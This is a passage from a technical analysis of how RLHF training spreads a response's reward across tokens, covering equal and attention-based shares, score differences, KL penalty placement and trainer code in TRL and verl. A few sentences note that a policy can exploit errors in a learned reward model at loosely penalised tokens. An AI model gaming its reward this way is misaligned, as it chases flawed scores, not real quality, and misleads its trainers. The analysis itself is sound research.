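| Equal shares | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

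The factor (T − t + 1)/T is the same whichever token the policy picks, so PPO still ranks the candidate tokens at each position correctly. However, the factor shrinks updates more at later positions. In a 500-token response, the last token's expected update is 0.2% of its size under the terminal reward. All positions share the same network weights, so when an early and a late position push those weights in different directions, the early one mostly determines the change. Standardising the advantages over the batch does not correct this imbalance.

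Equal shares come from older work on delayed rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes IRCR, a method that spreads an episode's return uniformly over all its steps. In tasks where every episode has the same number of steps, position weights are the only difference at λ = 1. Text is harder because the policy chooses when to stop.

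### Responses of different lengths

Suppose a policy has written 99 tokens. At token 100 it can end the response or continue to 200 tokens, and either response gets a score of 1.

| | Stop at token 100 | Continue to token 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Share per token | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Total for tokens 1 to 99 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| Reward-to-go from token 100, equal shares | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| Reward-to-go from token 100, terminal reward | 1 | 1 |

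Continuing halves the reward on the first 99 tokens and moves the other half to the tokens from 100 onward. GAE at token 100 counts only the gain, because it ignores rewards on earlier tokens. If the policy continues half the time, the exact baseline is 0.2575, so continuing has an advantage of +0.2475 and stopping has −0.2475. PPO therefore makes longer responses more likely, although the score is the same either way. The causal credit for continuing is zero under Zhang's definition, which is the expected difference in outcome between a choice and a reference choice from the same restored state.

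Even a large drop in quality would hardly remove this pressure toward longer responses. A 200-token response with a score of only 0.02 still gives token 100 a reward-to-go of 0.0101, slightly more than the 0.01 it would get if the response ended there with a perfect score of 1. The effect is smaller for earlier tokens. If a 100-token and a 200-token response both score 1, the reward-to-go at token t is higher in the longer one by (t − 1)/200, which is 0.045 at token 10 and zero at token 1. The pressure is therefore strongest where the policy might plausibly end the response, and the KL penalty is one of the few things that counteract it.

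With a score of −1, every sign flips. Stopping now gives −0.01 and continuing gives −0.505, so PPO shortens the response. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, but under equal shares it affects response length. Subtracting 2 from every score does not change the average gradient under the terminal reward at λ = 1, since a constant is a baseline. Under equal shares, it adds −2(T − t + 1)/T to the reward-to-go, which depends on length. In this example, that makes PPO favour shorter responses instead of longer ones. Centring the scores near zero reduces the effect on average, but it remains for any prompt whose scores are well above or below zero.

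Adding the earlier tokens' rewards back, as He and colleagues do in their proof, would remove the bias from the gradient. But each token would then get the full score, so the reward would no longer be redistributed.

### The comparison with an untrained critic

The terminal reward has a length problem of its own when λ is below 1 and the critic is poor. With a critic that always outputs zero and λ = 0.95, the choice at token 100 gets these advantages:

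| | Stop at token 100 | Continue to token 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 1 | 0.006 |
| Equal shares | 0.01 | 0.099 |

The terminal reward pushes hard towards stopping, because very little of a score that arrives 100 tokens later reaches token 100. Equal shares push more weakly towards continuing. It is therefore not obvious which scheme has the smaller bias early in training. The comparison also varies along the response. At token 1, equal shares give 0.199 if the response ends at 100 tokens and 0.100 if it ends at 200, so there they favour the shorter response.

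The terminal reward's bias shrinks as the critic improves during training, but with equal shares the gap of 0.495 remains at every λ even when the critic is exact. An exact critic's later one-step errors average zero, so changing λ doesn't change the expected advantage, which is still computed from the biased reward-to-go.

Equal shares are easiest to justify early in training. In a 500-token response with a zero critic and λ = 0.95, the first token's advantage is about 4% of the score, whereas with a terminal reward it would be almost zero. Equal shares contain no information about which token mattered, but they carry the score back to the start of a long response. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' observation that their equal-share baseline stayed stable on long completions where terminal-reward runs often failed.

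### What the critic has to predict

With equal shares the critic has to predict

E[ R (T − t + 1)/T | s_t ],

the part of the score that the remaining tokens will receive. This requires a forecast of the response's length as well as its score, and of how the two vary together. If a 200-token response has a score of 1, the critic's targets at λ = 1 fall from 1 at the first token to 0.005 at the last, in steps of 0.005, instead of staying at 1.

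A critic can infer the current position from the text, but its target also depends on the remaining length. At token 100 of the example, the target is 0.01 if the response is about to end and 0.505 if it is not, so the best forecast is the average, 0.2575. If the policy ends the response, the one-step error is 0.01 − 0.2575 = −0.2475. If it continues, the error is 0.005 + 0.5 − 0.2575 = +0.2475. Both errors come entirely from the critic's uncertainty about length.

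Under score differences, a critic can cancel the redistribution by shifting its forecast by −Φ(s_t), because the state determines Φ(s_t). Here the matching shift would be −P_t, which depends on the finished response and cannot be computed from the text so far. The critic can only subtract the average of P_t over the possible endings, so the difference between P_t and that average stays in the advantage.

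### Attention shares

Attention shares replace the constant 1/T with weights that the reward model computes after reading the whole response. The token's choice can then change what earlier tokens receive even if the length stays the same. Suppose that a policy is choosing the third of four tokens, and that both options lead to a score of 1:

| | Shares of tokens 1 to 4 | Reward-to-go from token 3 |
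|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Option B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 |

PPO makes option B more likely. When the score is positive, PPO favours text that draws the reward model's attention away from earlier text, and when the score is negative, it favours text that leaves the attention there.

The size of the effect depends on how the reward model distributes its attention. If all of it falls on the last token, the scheme is the same as the terminal reward and has no bias. If all of it falls on the first token, every later token has a reward-to-go of zero, so the score provides no training signal for those tokens. As an intermediate case, suppose the last token always gets 30% of the attention and the others divide the rest equally. In the length example, stopping at token 100 then earns 0.3 and continuing earns about 0.65. The gap of about 0.35 is smaller than the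 0.495 under equal shares, but still large compared with a score of 1.

Chan and colleagues say that one limitation of their method is that all shares have the same sign, but they do not list this bias as a limitation. They suggest attribution methods such as DeepLIFT, which can give a token a negative contribution. Signed contributions would address the sign problem but not the bias, because they would still depend on text that the policy writes after the token.

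Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) raise a separate doubt about attention in *RREDCoT*, a method for spreading reward over segments of a model's reasoning. They distinguish attribution, which explains how a text came about, from credit, which explains how it earned its reward. They found that how strongly leaving out a segment affects the rest of the text correlates highly with the gradient that training already computes, and they speculate from this that weighting tokens by attention would add little. However, they took their measurements on the model that wrote the text, while attention shares come from the reward model when it produces the score. The objection seems stronger against a variant that Chan and colleagues also tried, which takes the weights from the policy's own attention.

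### The proof that attention shares are a form of shaping

Chan and colleagues argue that their method cannot change the optimal policy because it is potential-based shaping. They start from the version that adds the shares to the terminal reward, and define the potential P_t of state s_t as the score R multiplied by the sum of the shares up to the current token. The reward added at each token is then the difference between successive potentials, P_{t+1} − P_t = α_t R. However, the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell requires the potential to be a function of the state, and P_t depends on how the response ends.

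The proof writes the finished response as a function of the current state and the policy. Chan and colleagues note that this function is deterministic under greedy decoding, where the policy always picks its most likely token. PPO samples tokens instead, so the same state can lead to different responses. Suppose a first token can lead to a response that scores 1, where the token's share is 0.2, or to a response that scores −1, where its share is 0.6. The potential after that token would have to equal both 0.2 and −0.6.

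Greedy decoding does not fully close the gap either. Suppose a response has two tokens with equal shares, and the greedy second token leads to a score of 1 while an alternative leads to 2. The potential before the second token is 0.5, half the greedy completion's score. After the alternative it is 2, an increase of 1.5, but the alternative's share is only 1. The theorem requires the increase and the share to match for every token the policy could choose, because optimality depends on comparing those tokens.

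Chan and colleagues have an answer for sampling, which is to take expectations over completions. The potential then becomes E[P_t | s_t], which is a proper function of the state for a given policy. But the potential difference for token a is now

E[α_t R | s_t, a] + ( E[P_t | s_t, a] − E[P_t | s_t] ).

The first term is the token's expected share. The bracket is the change that the token causes in the expected reward of earlier tokens. It averages to zero over the policy's choices, so the shaping formula holds on average but fails for individual tokens, and the advantage is a comparison between individual tokens. The attention reward omits the bracket. In the length example, the bracket is +0.2475 for stopping and −0.2475 for continuing, and adding it would cancel the two spurious advantages, leaving both at zero.

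Chan and colleagues are right that redistribution preserves the optimal policy, but for a simpler reason than they give. Redistribution multiplies every policy's expected total reward by the same factor, 2 in the additive version and 1 in the weighted mix, so the best policy stays the best. This argument does not require a potential, and it also covers w = 1, where they say in an appendix that their proposition would not hold. Having the same optimal policy does not support their further claim that the method has no downside for finding a reward-maximising policy, because with these rewards PPO's update no longer estimates the gradient of the objective that defines the optimal policy.

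### Equal returns and equal advantages

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved a general form of the argument from totals in *RUDDER*, which presents a method for games and other tasks with delayed rewards. Li and colleagues cite this result in support of their own method. Two decision processes are strictly return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and have the same expected return for every episode. Each policy then has the same expected return in both processes, so they have the same optimal policies. At γ = 1, equal shares and attention shares satisfy the condition.

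The condition constrains only the total reward. A further theorem in RUDDER shows that advantages match those of the original task under what the paper calls an optimal redistribution, in which the expected sum of future rewards is zero after every step. The reward at each step must then equal, in expectation, the change in Q-value from the previous step. Giving every token an equal share of R is far from optimal in this sense, because R(T − t)/T is still to come after token t.

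For text, equal returns and a causal redistribution are enough to give equal advantages, even if the expected future reward is not zero. An appendix of *RUDDER* defines a redistribution as causal if the expected reward at a step, given the whole episode, depends only on the episode up to that step. The theorem on optimal redistribution assumes a special case of this. In text generation the state contains the entire history, so under a causal redistribution P_t is a function of s_t and drops out of the advantage as a baseline. Score differences are causal, unlike shares of the finished response.

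The closest published statement of the bias is in the same appendix and concerns look-ahead advice, a shaping method whose reward at step t depends on the action at step t + 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this a non-causal redistribution and say that it cannot be used directly to select the best action at step t. A token reward computed from the finished response depends on tokens much further ahead, up to the last one. The length example is calculated from the definitions of GAE and equal shares, not taken from a published result.

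Elsewhere, *RUDDER* treats the dependence on later steps as a source of noise. Two of the techniques it considers, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, divide a network's prediction among its inputs after it has processed the whole episode, as attention shares do. Arjona-Medina and colleagues observe that the resulting reward can be regarded as random, expect it to have high variance, and prefer differences between successive predictions. Averaging over more samples reduces the variance, but the average of P_t still varies with the token, so the bias remains. Their correction for imperfect redistributions does not remove the bias either, because it adds an estimate of the rewards still to come, and the missing part went to earlier tokens.

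The PPO experiments in *RUDDER* also use prediction differences. Across 52 Atari games, PPO with the redistributed reward had the higher final score in 29 and plain PPO in 23, with larger gains in games with long delays. The experiments provide modest evidence for causal redistribution, but they do not test shares of a finished episode.

Ielanskyi and colleagues apply the condition to reasoning models. They multiply each token's gradient by a weight and require the weights of a response to add up to 1. The default is an equal weight of 1/T. These weights do not pass through GAE, so they do not accumulate across tokens and the declining position weights do not arise. Length still has an effect, because each token in a longer response gets a smaller weight. Suppose that both endings in the length example are wrong and GRPO gives each response an advantage of −0.5. At token 100, stopping then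 gets a weighted advantage of −0.005 and continuing gets −0.0025, which favours the longer wrong answer. If both endings are right and the advantage is +0.5, the shorter answer is favoured.

Ielanskyi and colleagues object to methods that divide by the number of tokens in the batch or by a fixed maximum, arguing that the weights no longer add up to 1 and the optimal policy changes. But in the calculation, a fixed divisor gives both endings the same weight, so the update is a constant multiple of the unweighted one and the preference for either length disappears.

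## Derivation: token rewards added to the per-token KL penalty

The derivations so far left out the KL penalty because it adds the same amount to each scheme. They show which terms cancel, but not how strongly PPO weighs the penalty against the score. Some ways of splitting the score change that weight a great deal.

Write k_t = log π(a_t | s_t) − log π_ref(a_t | s_t) for the log-ratio at token t. The reward that PPO receives is

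r_t = r̃_t − β k_t.

Li et al. and Chan et al. both use this form. verl, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, subtracts the coefficient times the log-ratio from each token's score, then computes advantages and critic targets from the result.

Chan and colleagues' formula contains the full KL divergence between the two models at each position instead of the log-ratio of the sampled token. The two have the same average, but the log-ratio depends on the sampled token, while the full divergence depends only on the text so far. The full divergence therefore acts as a baseline at its own position and can't discourage the token choice that PPO is updating there. Chan and colleagues' listed settings specify the log-ratio version, and the pseudocode of Li and colleagues also uses it, so the code appears to be correct and the formula imprecise.

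### What the critic has to predict

With the penalty in the reward, the critic's target at λ = 1 is the remaining score minus the remaining KL cost:

V^π(s_t) = E[ r̃_t + … + r̃_T | s_t ] − β E[ k_t + … + k_T | s_t ].

The KL penalty applies at every token even without redistribution, so the critic gets evidence about it at every position, but evidence about a terminal score only at the final token.

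The total KL penalty also grows with the length of the response, though the score doesn't necessarily. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when a reasoning model can retry a problem, the penalty on an attempt of L tokens is about L times the penalty on the one-step decision whether to retry. If the average log-ratio is 0.03 per token and β is 0.02, the total penalty is 0.12 for a 200-token response and 1.2 for a 2,000-token response.

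This pressure towards short responses is weak compared with the length bias of equal shares. In the earlier example, continuing from 100 to 200 tokens raised the reward-to-go by 0.495 with no change in the score. The KL penalty for the extra 100 tokens would be 0.06.

### An uninformed critic favours the penalty

Suppose the critic outputs zero everywhere, λ is 0.95 and the reward is terminal. The advantage of a token d steps before the end is

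0.95^d R − β (k_t + 0.95 k_{t+1} + 0.95² k_{t+2} + …).

The score has weight 0.36 at a token 20 steps before the end and 0.006 at 100 steps. The token's own KL penalty always has weight 1. In the earlier example of a token whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.5, that penalty is 0.032 at β = 0.02. At 100 steps from the end, a score of 1 contributes 0.006, so the penalty is about five times as large.

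Dividing β by the weight on the score gives an effective KL coefficient, the price of a token's own deviation in units of the final score. For a 200-token response with β = 0.02:

| Steps before the end | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward, weight on R | 1 | 0.36 | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| Terminal reward, effective coefficient | 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Equal shares, weight on R | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.093 | 0.099 |
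| Equal shares, effective coefficient | 4 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

With a terminal reward, the policy stays close to the reference model early in the response and is fairly free near the end. When the reward is split equally across tokens, the policy is freer early and held closer near the end, but this effect is weaker except in the last few tokens.

The imbalance has no effect at the first step, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and every log-ratio is zero. The first updates driven by the score act mostly on late tokens, but all positions share the same weights, so the policy also drifts from the reference on early tokens. The penalty then pushes the policy back toward the reference on those early tokens, with almost no score to offset it until the critic improves.

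Score differences restore a reward at the token itself, and this reward enters the advantage with the same weight as the KL penalty. The reward can also be too large. In the summary that Huang and colleagues print, the word "alone" would get a reward of 2.10, about 65 times the 0.032 penalty above. While the critic is uninformed, a reward that large far outweighs the penalty whether or not it reflects quality.

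An accurate critic has the same effect without redistribution. The one-step error for any token but the last is then V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) − β k_t, which gives full weight to both the change in expected score and the token's KL penalty. Later errors average to zero, so λ no longer affects the balance between the two.

### The exchange rate at λ = 1

With λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so the reward-to-go determines the relative weights of score and KL. Under a terminal reward R, the reward-to-go at position t is R − β(k_t + … + k_T), so one unit of score offsets 1/β units of KL at every position.

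Score differences subtract Φ(s_t), which the earlier text has already settled. The rate does not change.

Equal shares multiply the score by (T − t + 1)/T and leave the KL costs alone. Dividing the whole reward-to-go by that factor gives

R − β · T/(T − t + 1) · (k_t + … + k_T),

so the effective coefficient is β·T/(T − t + 1). With T = 200 and β = 0.02 it is 0.02 at the first token, 0.04 at token 101, 0.2 at token 181 and 4 at the last token. Standardising the advantages cannot remove this, because it divides score and penalty by the same number at every position.

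Suppose there are two candidates for the last token, and one leads to a score higher by 1. Under the terminal reward, PPO stops updating this token once the odds of the better candidate are e^(1/0.02) = e^50 times the reference model's odds. Under equal shares, where the coefficient is 4, it stops at e^(1/4), or 1.28 times, so the policy's distribution for the last token would stay close to the reference model's however long training ran.

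Attention shares have the same effect to the extent that the reward model attends to early tokens. If the last token always receives 30% of the attention, its effective KL coefficient is 0.02/0.3, or 0.067. These figures assume a fixed length and fixed shares. When either can vary, earlier tokens' shares also add bias.

### The optimum under the penalty

Summed over the response, the objective is E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π now stands for the distribution over whole responses y to a prompt x. Its maximiser has a closed form. Define

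π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the divergence between π and π* gives

E_π[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (Bai, Yao and Zhang, 2026) applies this result to responses that are either correct or incorrect, where the optimum multiplies each correct response's probability by e^(1/β) before normalization.

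That factor is enormous at the coefficients people use. Li and colleagues set β to 0.02 on two of their tasks and 0.1 on the third. At 0.02, a score advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 5 × 10²¹. The exact optimum therefore puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring responses, and a practical run ends long before reaching it. The penalty matters there mainly through its effect on the path of training, which redistribution can change.

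The token-level form of the optimum comes from conditioning π* on the text so far. Define the soft value of a state as

V*(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(R/β) | s ],

where the average runs over the reference model's continuations from s. Then

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (V*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β ),

where V*(s, a) is the soft value after adding token a. The soft value of a finished response is its score R, and that of the bare prompt is β log Z(x).

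Rearranging gives β k_t = V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t) at the optimum, so the penalty on each token equals the token's gain in soft value. If the redistributed rewards were differences of V*, the combined reward r_t would be zero at every token. Under a terminal reward, every continuation from s_t would have the same reward-to-go, V*(s_t), which a critic could predict without error.

### The token-level formula in RED

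Li and colleagues give a different token-level optimum in an appendix, using the reward model's prefix scores where the formula above has soft values:

π(a_t | s_t) = π_ref(a_t | s_t) exp( (Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}) / β ) / Z_t(x).

The normaliser has to make the probabilities add up to 1 after each prefix, so in general it depends on the prefix as well as on the prompt and the position. The paper writes it as a function of the prompt and the position only.

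Suppose each response has two tokens, with A or B first and C or D second. The reference model gives each option probability 0.5, and β is 1. The final scores are 2 for AC, 0 for AD, and 1 for both BC and BD. Each prefix score is the average final score when the reference model completes the response from that point, which is 1 at the prompt, after A and after B.

| Response | Score | Optimum π* | Token formula with prefix scores |
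|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 2 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| AD | 0 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| BC | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| BD | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The token formula gives A and B equal probability, since neither changes the prefix score. The optimum gives A a probability of 0.61, because after A the policy can steer towards C. The soft value is therefore 1.43 after A and 1 after B. The token formula misses this preference for A because its normaliser is 1.54 after A but 1 after B. If the normaliser were the same after both, the product of the token probabilities would equal π*.

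The formula describes a policy that weighs each token's reward against that token's KL penalty and ignores everything later, as PPO would with γ = 0. PPO with score differences and γ = λ = 1 avoids this error and still optimizes toward π*.

The error does affect a claim about direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and treats β log(π/π_ref) as the implied reward. Li and colleagues sum the logarithm of their formula over each of two responses, cancel the normalisers, and recover the DPO loss. They conclude that DPO can implicitly perform any kind of redistribution. But in the example, the normalisers of AC and BC don't cancel. They leave a remainder of log 1.54 = 0.43 in a score gap of 1. *Se-DPO* (2026), a method that varies the KL strength by position, acknowledges the same problem in a footnote, which attributes it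 to different continuations creating different contexts.

A DPO policy that reached π* would imply one particular split of the reward across tokens, the differences in soft value. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2025) build on this in *DPO Meets PPO* by training with DPO first and then using the resulting token-wise signal as the reward in PPO. These token rewards already take the KL penalty into account, unlike prefix scores from an ordinary reward model.

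### Adaptive control of β

Many implementations adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. The controller in verl multiplies the coefficient after each update by

1 + clip(KL/target − 1, −0.2, 0.2) · n/horizon,

where KL is the measured divergence, n is the number of steps taken and the horizon sets how slowly β reacts. If the divergence is 50% above target, the clip reduces the error to 0.2. With n = 16 and a horizon of 10,000, β would grow by 0.032% per update and need about 2,200 updates to double.

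Chan and colleagues use adaptive control with a KL target of 6 and an initial coefficient of 0.2, and keep the target the same for every reward scheme. This makes the comparison fairer than a fixed β would, because a scheme that learns faster also drifts faster from the reference model, and the controller then raises β. Li and colleagues list a single coefficient for each task. Their redistributed runs moved further from the reference model as their rewards rose, so part of the gain may come from allowing a larger KL divergence.

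The controller adjusts β using only the total divergence, so it can't undo the position profile of equal shares, where the last token's coefficient is 200 times the first token's for any β. If the late tokens barely diverge, the total falls below target and the controller lowers β, which lets the early tokens diverge further. Changing β also shifts the critic's target, because the predicted KL penalty scales with β, but at the speed given above the critic should track the shift easily.

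### The penalty in the loss instead of the reward

Some algorithms, such as GRPO, leave the penalty out of the reward and add it directly to the policy's loss. The critic, if there is one, then predicts only the remaining score, and the KL term does not enter GAE.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, work out what this does to the gradient. The gradient of the expected KL has two parts:

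E[ Σ_t ∇k_t + Σ_t k_t ∇ log π(y) ].

The first part of the gradient comes from the log-ratio itself changing with the weights, and the second from the policy's samples changing. A penalty in the reward produces only the second part, while a penalty in the loss produces only the first because automatic differentiation does not pass through sampling. For the plain log-ratio, the first part averages to zero for the same reason that baselines leave the policy gradient unbiased. The reward version is therefore unbiased, and the loss version applies no penalty on average, however large β is.

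Implementations that put the penalty in the loss mostly use another estimator, K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π. It has the same average as the log-ratio and less noise. In the loss, its gradient is that of the forward divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π). In the reward, its gradient is the correct gradient minus that of the forward divergence, and the result can have the wrong sign. The entries are for a token with two options, where the reference model gives the first option probability 0.1 and the policy gives it p. Each entry is the gradient of the penalty with respect to the first option's logit, and a positive value pushes the policy back towards the reference.

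| | p = 0.12 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio in the reward (correct) | 0.022 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Log-ratio in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.002 | 0.15 | −0.82 |

Close to the reference model, using K3 in the loss approximates the correct gradient well. Far from the reference, it pushes the policy back much harder than the correct gradient would. Using K3 in the reward has almost no effect near the reference and pushes the policy further away once it is far from the reference.

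Experiments by Shah and colleagues fit this pattern. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward, using a baseline computed from other samples instead of a critic. Training was stable with the log-ratio in the reward or K3 in the loss, but it was unstable with the log-ratio in the loss and collapsed with K3 in the reward. The unbiased version also gave better models on the training domain and on science questions outside it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports a similar test with an 8B Llama 3 model. At every β tested, the plain estimate in the loss needed a higher KL than the other estimates to reach the same reward. The others performed alike. The paper attributes this similarity to the low divergence in those runs and expects differences in longer training.

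Even with the right gradient at each position, a KL penalty in the loss leaves out a token's effect on later KL penalties. In the two-token example, suppose the loss contains the exact divergence at each position and the critic predicts only the score. After A, the policy chooses C with probability 0.88, so its expected score is 1.76, against 1 after B. It then chooses A with probability 0.68, compared with 0.61 at the optimum. This probability is too high because the first token's update doesn't account for the KL of 0.33 that comes from favouring C after A. Subtracting 0.33 from 1.76 gives 1.43, the soft value after A.

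Bai and colleagues include these future KL penalties in a method without a critic. Each token's weight is the response's advantage minus the KL penalties of the current token and those that follow. The reference is a regularly updated copy of the recent policy, so the penalty limits the size of updates but lets the policy move far from its starting point. Summing all future penalties is noisy, so they clip each one and sum only those within a window. In their tests, an intermediate window gave better results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, than a very short window or the full remainder of the response. PPO's λ of 0.95 acts as a soft window of about 20 tokens, but a critic can estimate the penalties beyond it.

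Moving the penalty into the loss does not fix the problem with giving each token an equal share of the score, because the score's gradient still shrinks towards the end of the response while the penalty does not. verl standardises advantages after adding the KL term to them. Moving the penalty into the loss excludes it from that standardisation, so its weight relative to the score then varies with the spread of scores in each batch.

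### Different penalties for different tokens

Giving each token an equal share of the reward varies the KL penalty across tokens as a side effect. Several authors vary the penalty deliberately, but they disagree about which tokens should get the looser one.

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to longer numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. They found a few critical tokens where the model had to read one more digit than it was used to. A mistake on one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer, and the pre-trained model was much less certain about them than about others.

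One variant of the penalty multiplies each token's term by a power of the pre-trained model's certainty, which is 1 when that model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it finds all tokens equally likely. The policy can then deviate where the pre-trained model was unsure. For a model trained on seven digits and tuned on eight, this clearly beat the standard penalty, under which the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to where it started. The test covers only one small model on a simple task, and the weighting does not help when the pre-trained model is confidently wrong.

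*MGE-PO* (2026) applies a milder version to mathematical reasoning. It weights each token's KL penalty by 1 + 0.2 · (1 − H/H̄), where H is the token's entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and H̄ is the batch average. A token with zero entropy gets a weight of 1.2, one with twice the average entropy gets 0.8, and one with six times the average gets 0. The paper warns that the average weight does not determine the total strength of the penalty, because weights and KL values can be correlated. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sorts tokens by whether they are necessary for the reasoning. Essential tokens keep the normal penalty. Once a response exceeds its length limit, redundant tokens lose the penalty, and the loss discourages them directly.

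*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) instead constrains the policy most tightly on the most important tokens. It argues that these tokens dominate the implied reward, so a policy can gain the most there by exploiting errors in the reward.

Much of this disagreement depends on how far one trusts the reward. A loose KL penalty at decisive tokens does little harm when the reward comes from an arithmetic checker, because a well-chosen token can't fool it. A learned reward model can be fooled, and its scores for unfinished text, which redistribution uses, are probably its least reliable outputs. If the token rewards come from those scores, a loose penalty at the tokens with the largest rewards would weaken the restraint on the policy where errors in Φ are most likely to be large.

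*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) scales its penalty by the size of each token's advantage. The penalty limits the size of each update, which PPO normally does by clipping. A uniform penalty restrains tokens with small advantages too much and those with large advantages too little, and in the paper's ablations the scaled version did better with both divergences tested. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) notes that a KL penalty towards the previous policy can replace clipping, which gives PPO two KL terms with different reference points. Score differences add noise to the advantages while the critic is still learning, so a penalty scaled by the advantage would be stronger on noisy tokens as well as on important ones.

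## Published code: normalising token rewards and mixing them with the terminal score

The derivations so far passed the token rewards straight to GAE, but real trainers also rescale and clip at several points between the reward model and the policy loss. GAE is linear in the rewards and the critic's forecasts, so multiplying both by ten only multiplies every advantage by ten. Clipping is not linear, and dividing by a batch statistic rescales the rewards by a factor that depends on how the method splits the score across tokens. A setting that is harmless for a terminal reward can therefore distort a redistributed one.

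### The order of steps

Chan and colleagues ran their experiments on TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face. Its older PPO trainer takes one score per response. With score scaling on, it divides each score by the running standard deviation of the scores, and a further option subtracts their running mean first. It then clips the score if the user has set a limit. After adding the score to the last token and a KL term to every token, the trainer can also whiten the token rewards, dividing them by their standard deviation over all tokens in the batch, before it computes GAE.

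verl starts later in this chain, with one score per token already in place. It sets the critic's targets from the raw advantages and only then standardises the advantages over all response tokens in the batch.

Li and colleagues print pseudocode for the reward computation, and it ends where reinforcement learning begins.

| Step | TRL, older PPO trainer | verl, PPO functions | Li and colleagues, pseudocode |
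|---|---|---|---|
| Scale or clip the score | Optional | None | None |
| Place the score | Last token | Takes one score per token | Score differences, mixed with the terminal score |
| Subtract the KL penalty | Every token | Every token | Every token |
| Whiten the token rewards | Optional | None | None |
| Set the critic's targets | Before standardising advantages | Before standardising advantages | Not shown |
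| Standardise the advantages | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

Li and colleagues use the benchmark from PKU's safe-rlhf project in their experiments. A trainer that receives these rewards could still clip or rescale them. The pseudocode takes differences over the whole sequence, prompt included, so the trainer has to discard everything before the first response token and after the end-of-sequence token. It places the terminal score by searching the response for the end-of-sequence token. If the search follows Python's convention and returns −1 when it finds nothing, the terminal part of a cut-off response lands on the last prompt token, where the trainer would ignore it. This has no effect at w = 1, because the terminal part is zero.

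### Where a token reward can enter

The older TRL trainer does not accept per-token rewards. Hugging Face's documentation specifies a reward function that returns a single value, and the trainer raises an error if a score has more than one dimension. Chan and colleagues modified the trainer class to accept a sequence of token rewards.

verl needs no such change, but the choice of advantage estimator decides whether the split has any effect. Six of the nine estimators in its PPO file begin by adding up the token rewards of each response. GRPO is one of them. Another is RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. Score differences add up to R − Φ(x), and the comparison within a prompt cancels Φ(x), so both algorithms make the same update as with a terminal reward. Li and colleagues also report RLOO runs with redistributed rewards.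 If their implementation summed the rewards as verl's does, those runs could differ from plain RLOO only by chance, so it presumably keeps the token positions in some way.

REINFORCE++, another of verl's estimators, keeps token rewards at their positions and has no critic. It gives each token its reward-to-go, then standardises over the batch. This is equivalent to using λ = 1 with a critic that always outputs zero. When the token rewards are score differences, Φ(s_t) is therefore the only baseline that depends on the text throughout training, so the quality of the prefix scores should matter more than in PPO.

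When an agent calls tools, its transcript contains tokens that the policy did not write, such as search results, and verl's GAE function skips these tokens and any reward on them. Suppose the prefix score is 1.0 when the policy finishes a search query and 2.5 after the search result. The rise of 1.5 falls on skipped tokens, so no advantage includes it. The rise depends on the query that the policy wrote, so dropping it is not equivalent to subtracting a baseline. Adding the 1.5 to the last token of the query fixes this, since the next state in which the policy acts already includes the result. Shares have a similar problem, which Chan and colleagues avoid by rescaling the attention weights over only the policy's tokens.

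### Clipping and scaling the score

Clipping is safe if the trainer clips every prefix score to a fixed range before taking differences. The clipped score is then just another potential, and the token rewards add up to the clipped R minus the clipped Φ(x).

Clipping the differences changes the objective. In the summary that Huang and colleagues print, the rewards of the last four tokens add up to 5.28, and clipping each to ±1 would reduce the total to 3.11. The amount removed depends on the words the policy chose, so PPO would come to favour text whose prefix score rises in many small steps over text whose score rises in a few large ones.

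Scaling the score before subtracting the KL penalty changes their relative weight. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the trainer divides by it, each unit of the original score counts for a fifth as much while the KL penalty stays the same, which is equivalent to raising β from 0.02 to 0.1. If the trainer uses a running standard deviation, the effective β changes with the estimate.

A trainer that scales R has to scale the prefix scores too. Otherwise, the differences still telescope and the objective is unaffected, but the potential is five times too large for the returns it should predict, and the critic has to learn to cancel it.

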